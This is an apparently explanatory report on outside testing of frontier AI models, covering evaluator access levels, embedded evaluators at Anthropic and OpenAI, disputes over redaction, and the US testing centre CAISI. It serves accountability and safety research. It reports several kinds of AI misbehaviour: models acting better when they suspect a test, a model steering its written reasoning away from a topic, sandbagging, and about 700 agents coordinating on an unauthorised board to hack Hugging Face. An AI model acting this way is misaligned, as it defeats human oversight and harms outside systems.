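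AL2 adds grey-box access, a partial view of the model's workings. The evaluator can fine-tune the model on its own data, which may bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. This gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. The evaluator can also see how the filters respond to each attack, and it gets log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting its answer with a particular word, an evaluator who sees only the answers might need thousands of runs to estimate that chance, but one with log-probabilities can read it directly. Better access can therefore partly make up for limited time, though someone still has to design the fine-tuning and interpret the numbers.

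At AL3, evaluators have white-box access. They can read and change the model's activations, which are its internal signals as it produces an answer. They can also see gradients, which show how small changes to the model's internal numbers would affect its output, and train the model further toward goals they choose. The developer shares its full internal test reports and detailed information about the training data, and gives evaluators more than 20 business days for testing. Evaluators can then look for abilities that prompting doesn't reveal, or for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Finding nothing would not prove the model safe, but it would be stronger evidence than the same result from a test with less access.

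The researchers suggest AL1 for minor updates and models that pose little risk, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps, when the release decision depends on the result. They believe developers could offer AL2 now. The evidence for AL3 is thinner because it comes mostly from models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. As of January 2026, the researchers knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed commercial model.

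Real tests don't match a single level exactly, and a developer can truthfully advertise deep access while giving evaluators too little time to use it. For Astra, SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint, and the private red-teamers had what OpenAI calls grey-box access, with feedback on which layer of the safeguards had blocked an attack. Apollo could read the model's reasoning but had only three days, much less than even AL1 requires.

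### Apollo's case for looking inside

Apollo Research's argument for deeper access starts from evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, it will behave worse in use than its test results suggest. In *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, Apollo argues that evaluators should now assume evaluation awareness affects every black-box result.

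In an experiment with OpenAI's o3, researchers edited the model's reasoning as it worked and counted how often it went on to take covert actions. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages in a related experiment, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, the results show that believing it was in a test affected what o3 did. Evaluators with ordinary black-box access can't edit a model's reasoning this way.

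Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal whether it has recognised a test, because it can do so without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned a test in only 0.8%. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals associated with this awareness in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

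Apollo Research asks for access to at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer has a tool that makes its model less likely to identify a situation as a test, Apollo wants outside evaluators to have it too. More generally, it proposes that they get the same kinds of access the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well.

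Apollo sells its expertise in this kind of testing, so it would benefit if developers agreed. Its examples of examining a model's internals also come from Anthropic's staff, who know their own models well. These examples show that the methods can reveal something, but not how much an outside team would find in a week or two.

OpenAI's later results with Astra nonetheless strengthen the argument. At one of the model's higher reasoning settings, Apollo found that Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. Astra also controls what it writes in its reasoning much better than earlier models. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form or content of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. With reasoning of moderate length, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for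 GPT-5.6 Sol. When Astra was told not to think about a trivia question, it filled its reasoning with a description of sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text, so its written reasoning is still useful for difficult tasks. But the company concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading it. A developer that accepts this for its own testing will find it hard to justify leaving outside evaluators without those methods.

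### Leaks, theft and cost

Developers have reasons to be careful about the access they give evaluators. A helpful-only model would also be useful to criminals. Log-probabilities can help someone work out details of a model's design. An evaluator who has seen how a filter works knows how to get round it, and an evaluator who tests models for several companies may unintentionally pass one company's trade secrets to another.

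In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) tried to sort these risks by kind of access. Their study for the British defence think tank RUSI drew on 39 experts, including staff from frontier developers, and had Google's support. Their matrix rates how much each kind of access would contribute to harms such as theft, jailbreaks and accidental exposure. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access.

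Sending a model requests and reading its answers has a high risk rating only for jailbreaks. Its rating for theft is medium, because someone could train an imitation on a large number of answers. Reading the model's internals rates high for theft and accidental exposure. Changing the internals is the riskiest, with high ratings for tampering, jailbreaks, harmful use of the model, and access that continues after it should have ended.

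These ratings seem to conflict with the view that AL2 is safe enough to offer now, because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which Hurel and colleagues place in their riskiest category. Much of the conflict goes away if the evaluator fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers, since changes to that copy can't reach the public version. The remaining danger is that someone misuses the copy, which may have lost its safeguards. The two groups also use the labels differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning in AL1, while the RUSI study puts it in AL2, so a contract that promised "AL1 access" would need to list what the evaluator will get.

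The matrix covers what could happen, and its ratings are presented as indicative and some of its threats as hypothetical. Most of the examples come from settings other than safety testing. The closest case is from 2023, when Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. That leak is a good reason not to hand over the weights, but a much weaker reason to refuse access through the developer's own servers, where evaluators can use activations or fine-tuning without getting a copy of the model.

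The RUSI study recommends protections for this kind of arrangement. The developer can use a secure environment that prevents downloads, log what evaluators do and make their credentials expire automatically. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. Some protections, such as vetting staff and inspecting an evaluator's security, take time, so a developer that starts them only when the model is ready will shorten the test.

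Evaluators can also reduce the risk themselves. METR said in February 2026 that it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only the researchers evaluating a model can send it requests or see its answers. New employees practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

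METR's technical measures cover much of what the RUSI study recommends for evaluators. Staff log in with phishing-resistant credentials, and most services accept only approved devices. Software monitors accounts for signs of compromise, and METR has its security tested and audited at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, for which an outside auditor checks whether suitable security controls are in place on a particular date, but not whether they work over a longer period. These precautions make leaks and stolen credentials less likely, but a developer still has to trust the few people who see the model.

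Even if METR's security is good, the developer's staff still have to set up access, answer questions, supervise the work and respond to the findings, often in the busiest weeks before a launch. A longer test may also delay the release. Charnock and colleagues recommend appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation, as companies in other industries do. They also argue, without calculating it, that the benefits of more access might outweigh the drawbacks. A company racing a competitor may well view an extra two weeks differently from an evaluator who needs them to finish the test.

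## Who sets the terms for evaluators, and can they report freely?

Frontier developers usually choose their outside evaluators, so they can decline to invite them back. An evaluator that falls out with a developer cannot get access to that company's unreleased models elsewhere, so the developer can influence a report without asking for any changes. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI who now runs the company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off, even if nobody says so.

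One contract that Reuters saw could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Technology companies commonly require the same of other firms they work with. In safety evaluation, though, a trade secret may also be important evidence. For example, details of how a company trained a model might help a rival build a similar one, but they might also help an evaluator judge whether the model learned to cheat.

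### The terms METR accepted in early 2026

From February 16 to March 16, 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR was unusually open about the terms in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, as well as non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved the release of particular non-public facts, and METR then wrote a public report covering all four.

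The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and made minor edits in response to their comments. METR had less freedom under some of its earlier agreements, which required it to submit evaluation reports for approval.

Other terms favoured the companies. Any company could leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information. Readers can therefore see which companies stayed, but not whether others joined and then left.

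The companies could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR flagged a redaction only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Some interesting details that supported METR's main claims were redacted without a note.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected both the pilot's design and decisions along the way. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety.

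Leaving out a poorly supported claim is normal editorial caution. The lack of comparisons is a greater loss, because a customer or regulator would want to know whether one of the four companies was much worse than the others at controlling its agents.

### The case for working inside the company

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) makes the case for embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access to a developer's systems, staff and documents as its own risk assessors. The paper came from GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

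The researchers mainly argue that some risks depend on how a company uses its models, so testing a model alone can't measure them. Suppose a developer has software that flags suspicious behaviour by its own AI agents. A remote evaluator can test whether a model misbehaves, but will struggle to find out whether the software covers all the important agents or whether anyone reads the alerts. An embedded evaluator can examine the software, read the logs and question the people responsible, and can investigate unexpected findings more easily than a remote one.

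Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site work can be more secure, since the company can keep sensitive material on its own premises. Evaluators who already know the systems may find weaknesses that would otherwise cause an incident, and they can respond faster if one happens. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production.

Embedded evaluators will come across the developer's trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and they may uncover improprieties that create legal trouble for it. The developer's employees also have to spend time helping them. The researchers suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, limiting what they can take away and making them wait before they work for a competitor.

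Under the proposal, embedded assessments would run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. A developer that refused a request for information would have to explain why. It could redact sensitive material under a narrow rule, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the redactions affected the conclusions. A senior employee would be accountable for responding to the findings, and serious unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The developer would also publish a plan stating which recommendations it intended to adopt.

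In a modest early example from March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents. According to METR (2026), it gave Anthropic the resulting 26-page report, while some of METR's own staff received a redacted version.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a similar exercise at OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. Each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. The two had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose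 the redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. They expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

### The Hugging Face investigation

While that exercise was under way, OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate a July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a hacking test called ExploitGym. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack.

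OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on July 29. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI asked for one of the questions, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training, though METR had recently proposed that an independent investigation of such an incident should cover both. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes. The report could therefore explain a good deal about the agents but much less about the company's responsibility for what they did.

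The original plan was for two days at OpenAI. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how an attack happened, but they don't reliably show how most of the agents behaved.

After the investigators raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6, and again on August 15 and 16. On the third visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by a simple search for agents that used the main message board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts had gaps.

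The extra data let the investigators correct at least one mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE", a term that appeared often in the messages, meant a stage of a large joint project. On the third visit they learned it was an agent's name, usually belonging to one that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had ended the investigation after the two planned days, the investigators might have published the wrong interpretation.

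The investigators still couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access even for its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to request datasets. The material was far too large to read in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running the same model. The investigators didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

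METR and Redwood took no payment, though OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free use of its models and raised the limits on how fast they could use them. Nine OpenAI researchers also spoke to METR and Redwood in some depth.

The investigators had the right to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They also made corrections and revised the report for structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from the company.

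The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report noted it. But they acknowledged that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Readers can examine the remaining evidence but can't compare the drafts to see how much the emphasis changed.

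### The dispute over publication

In an essay on September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. That month he also committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised evaluators access like that of employees, and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea.

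On September 18 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members work in a field that stood to gain from these promises, published a letter listing minimum conditions for such evaluations to be credible. More than 100 people signed it at first, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the total later passed 200. Staff of METR, SecureBio and other evaluators also signed in a personal capacity.

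The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. It also says a developer should not own or govern its evaluators, or tie any reward to their findings. The signatories want each developer to embed evaluators from several organisations, so that those with different expertise can say publicly where they disagree.

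The letter allows redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety, but only through a time-limited process. It says evaluators should be able to disclose their access and the broader terms of their work, and to speak directly to the developer's board. They should have the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, including private conversations with staff. The letter also says they need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and the loss of funding, if they reach unflattering conclusions.

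The letter accepts that developers may redact intellectual property, which leaves room for disagreement about what qualifies. A developer that defines it broadly could remove much of the evidence for a finding while still letting the evaluator state the conclusion.

In the week of October 12, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish. As of October 5, weeks after their public promises, both companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to two people familiar with the talks. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

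The companies worried that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring embedded evaluators from working at another developer at the same time. The second rule could be difficult for METR, depending on how broadly it applied, because METR works with several developers and has few people to divide among them.

Security at evaluators is a reasonable concern. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information.

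Anthropic replied that Reuters had not accurately described all of its discussions. It said it had told evaluators it had worked with before that they controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides established a working relationship. By this account, Anthropic would have the most control over new evaluators, who have the least reputation to lose and the least bargaining power.

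OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The pilot at OpenAI that ended in August had been more restrictive, because evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions. OpenAI may have changed its policy since then, or may not have considered the pilot standard.

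In its own proposal on October 14, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. A day later, Anthropic announced new terms that gave METR much of what the Forum had asked for.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-level system of access and publication rights that Anthropic was still developing.

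| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrowly defined investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic can withhold approval of the report |
| Second | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed | Anthropic can redact information, and the evaluator can challenge this publicly |
| Third | Close to that of an employee | Similar to the second tier | Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, and the evaluator can question them publicly |

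METR was the only evaluator in the third tier. Six of its employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

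Anthropic could not veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that Anthropic could require redactions in areas such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. METR could then say publicly what kind of information had been redacted and whether it agreed with the decision, as long as it didn't reveal the information. This is a useful protection because a developer that redacted too much would risk a public complaint from its own evaluator. But METR still couldn't show readers the redacted evidence, even if it thought they should see it.

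SecureBio was in the first tier and needed Anthropic's permission to publish. It had already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication rights after the new review, so SecureBio was assessing the company that would decide whether to grant them.

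The third tier came close to meeting the Forum's conditions on access and editorial control. But the terms Reuters reported include no commitment to keep using METR after an unfavourable report, and only one organisation had this level of access.

Anthropic compared the arrangement with the way regulators place permanent inspectors in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that large banks have whole teams of inspectors, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that six people could not audit a frontier developer. METR's team would inevitably miss things, he said, because they would have to read a huge volume of internal documents while designing their own evaluations. Krell still preferred the arrangement to having none, but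 thought people should treat it as a pilot.

The objection is a strong reason not to take METR's silence about some part of Anthropic as a sign that all is well there. It gives less reason to doubt the problems METR does report, because even one embedded researcher can find a real flaw. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic, and argued that such oversight also serves the company, since an AI model going rogue is a business risk. Companies that believe this may offer access without being legally required to, but they can still reconsider when a report embarrasses them.

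By early December, neither OpenAI nor Google appeared to have announced terms for a continuing arrangement like METR's at Anthropic. OpenAI had hosted the monitoring exercise and the Hugging Face investigation, and had promised further embedded evaluation with editorial independence. Google had taken part in METR's four-company pilot. Both had signed the White House accord that calls for independent evaluation.

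### What deeper access produced

METR was willing to criticise Anthropic before it entered the third tier. For a review in March 2026, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) reviewed the original version of February 11 and a revision it received on March 3. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and it promised a new review if any differences between the two materially affected its opinions. This discouraged Anthropic from winning METR's approval for one text and publishing a weaker one.

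In May, METR (2026) published its finding that the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the level of detail in the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. The survey therefore provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

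On October 20 METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It thought the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

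Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR could report that conclusion, but readers couldn't see the examples.

The problem was much greater in METR's November 5 report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR worked on it from August 12 to October 29, using staff interviews and data about training, computing and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

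METR also estimated that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, though it considered this number very uncertain. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate on the company's benchmark index was higher, at 1.9 times, because METR had access to newer, unreleased models and included them. The range around METR's estimate was 1.5 to 2.8, so the two figures are compatible.

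Because METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and other internal data, it could also check the public version against them. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement more than was ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret some of the data, so another expert might have read it differently.

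The blogger thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the report's analysis of bottlenecks that could slow progress. METR had seen no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it said that it wasn't confident in this conclusion and that its understanding of the subject had changed several times during the project. Readers would need the redacted analysis to judge how much weight to give the conclusion.

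Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details of what was driving the speed-up were redacted because they were commercially sensitive and because publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

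The roadmap argument is partly convincing, since a public explanation of how to speed up AI research would reach every competitor. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell whether a given redaction protected safety or the company's business. A second evaluator could read the evidence in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR, without revealing anything to Anthropic's rivals. This is a good reason for each developer to embed several organisations, as the Forum demands.

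The redactions also make it harder to tell whether Anthropic is following its own rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has further requirements for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that based on her reading of the policy and METR's report, Anthropic seemed to have already crossed that threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

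McCandlish also said that METR's work on this report had begun well before Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators and was separate from that commitment. The broad right to redact in November therefore does not show how Anthropic would treat the same evidence under the narrower right in the third tier. Some of that evidence might count as model architecture, but data about computing, training results and the pace of research would be harder to fit into the categories Anthropic has described.

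After Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, Anthropic also planned an independent METR review alongside its own analysis, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this inquiry is separate from the November report. Because METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, incidents and research, a falling-out between them would remove much of the company's outside scrutiny at once.

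### Employees who talk to evaluators

Even an evaluator with extensive access depends on employees to explain documents and mention problems that nobody has written down. Employees may be reluctant to do this if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

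They also disagree with the company about what role contact with METR played in the dismissals. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still break a rule about what to share or how. Without seeing the messages and the rules that applied to them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI punished a real breach or used its confidentiality policy against people who were too open.

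In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement about safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's system cards, resigned the same week. In a public essay quoted in thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he argued that AI companies were not nearly careful enough and that new rules would not be sufficient without a change in their culture.

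The dispute helps explain why both METR and the Forum want private conversations with employees. A private interview would keep what an employee said from their managers, but it would not protect the employee if the company later accused them of sharing too much. To provide that protection, a developer would have to state in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator and promise not to punish them for staying within those limits.

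## How dependable is testing by the US government?

CAISI, the testing centre in the US Commerce Department, has a different weakness from METR or SecureBio. Developers have good reasons not to offend it, but the president's appointees choose its director and can stop it from publishing. In 2026 the Trump administration removed one director after four days and halted CAISI's public reports on models. It also created a second testing scheme, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, decides which models need a review.

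### What a developer gets from CAISI

CAISI can test a model before and after its release, often with the model's safeguards reduced. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists that CAISI convenes. CAISI can't order a company to change anything, but NIST expects the information it shares to lead companies to improve their products voluntarily.

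Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's own testing, according to NewsGhana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. CAISI's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who once led work on aligning models at OpenAI. Since March 2026, CAISI has also worked with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to test AI systems without exposing confidential data, as Edwards reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (2026). This could help protect both the government's secret knowledge about weapons and the companies' trade secrets.

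CAISI also helps build new tests. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions could come from either a legitimate chemist or a poisoner. Scale tried them on about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway. They did not tend to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low. These results come from FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses CAISI's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

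Scale is keeping DualChem's questions private so that models can't learn the answers in training, which should keep the test useful for longer than a public exam. But Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, and its first test appeared 20 months later, so a developer facing an unfamiliar risk can't count on CAISI having a test ready.

CAISI focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and leaves out much of what UK AISI and several private evaluators study, such as whether models deceive people, sabotage research or ignore instructions. Developers therefore learn little from a good CAISI result about misalignment, including the kind of behaviour that led OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

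### What the agreements commit each side to

NIST announced CAISI's latest agreements in May 2026 without including their text. The announcement describes what the agreements allow, including work in classified settings, but doesn't mention how many models a company must submit, how long CAISI has to test each one, or whether the company must wait for the results before releasing a model.

The announcement also doesn't include terms for ending an agreement. No law requires a company to submit its models or CAISI to test them, so either could probably withdraw, perhaps after a notice period. For a company, withdrawing would be riskier politically than legally, because CAISI's parent department also imposed the June export controls on Anthropic.

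The terms of a testing agreement can change even if neither side leaves it. CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. NIST says the new agreements are flexible so that testing can keep up with AI, but flexible terms also give a developer less to rely on.

### Names, directors and missing reports

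The administration took the word "safety" out of the centre's name in 2025. Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware, though the work itself changed little. NIST later also dropped the word from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 organisations that advises on measurement, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The change to "Super Intelligence" followed a September 2026 order for agencies to use that term for AI.

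Removing a director probably did more damage than the new names. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, moved across the country and gave up Anthropic equity to lead CAISI in April 2026. White House officials were reportedly concerned about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the government. Burns was removed after four days and replaced by Chris Fall. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, and some will now hesitate to join CAISI.

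In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The testing itself seems to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it was carrying on as before. Developers can still get private feedback, but they can't cite a public CAISI report to support their claims, and nobody else can check what CAISI found. DualChem doesn't show that the halt on publishing has ended, because Scale published it and evaluated the models.

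Transformer also noticed that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI's tests may have been weaker, or its findings may have stayed private.

Part of the problem is that CAISI has little money. Transformer put its funding for the year at about $15 million, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. UK AISI had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. If several companies finished models in the same month, CAISI would have to rush or skip some tests.

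A government shutdown could also interrupt CAISI's work, because CAISI relies on annual funding from Congress. The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025. Neither NIST's May announcement nor Transformer's account of CAISI's troubles mentions a missed test, and CAISI spent a week with Claude Opus 4.5 before its release that November. So any interruption was probably short, but we don't know whether a test planned for October would have gone ahead.

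### The June 2026 order

The administration decided it needed more than CAISI's agreements because of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which in April found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models before release.

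Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models are "covered frontier models", meaning their cyber abilities cross a classified threshold. The director consults several other officials, including the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The order doesn't name NIST, CAISI's parent agency, as part of this consultation, though officials had to consult NIST when they designed the scheme.

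A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners". Officials help choose these partners, which get early access so they can, for example, find flaws in their own systems. A full 30 days contains at least 20 weekdays, which is enough to meet the four-week benchmark for outside testing and much longer than the week CAISI had with Claude Opus 4.5. But a developer could offer less time.

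An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump called off a planned signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could fit the review around their other preparations without delaying a launch. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), Sacks also said the framework should apply only to a real jump in cyber abilities, not to every new version of a model.

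The order rules out using its provisions to create a licensing requirement. Trump may have had little choice. In May, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examined whether any law would let a president force companies to submit their models. It took the Defense Production Act most seriously. That act allows the government to prioritise defence contracts, pay for the production of critical goods and collect information from industry. The paper concluded that making a company hand over a model did not fit neatly into any of these powers. Just Security likewise argued that courts would immediately block a permit system with no plausible statute behind it.

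### The framework completed in August

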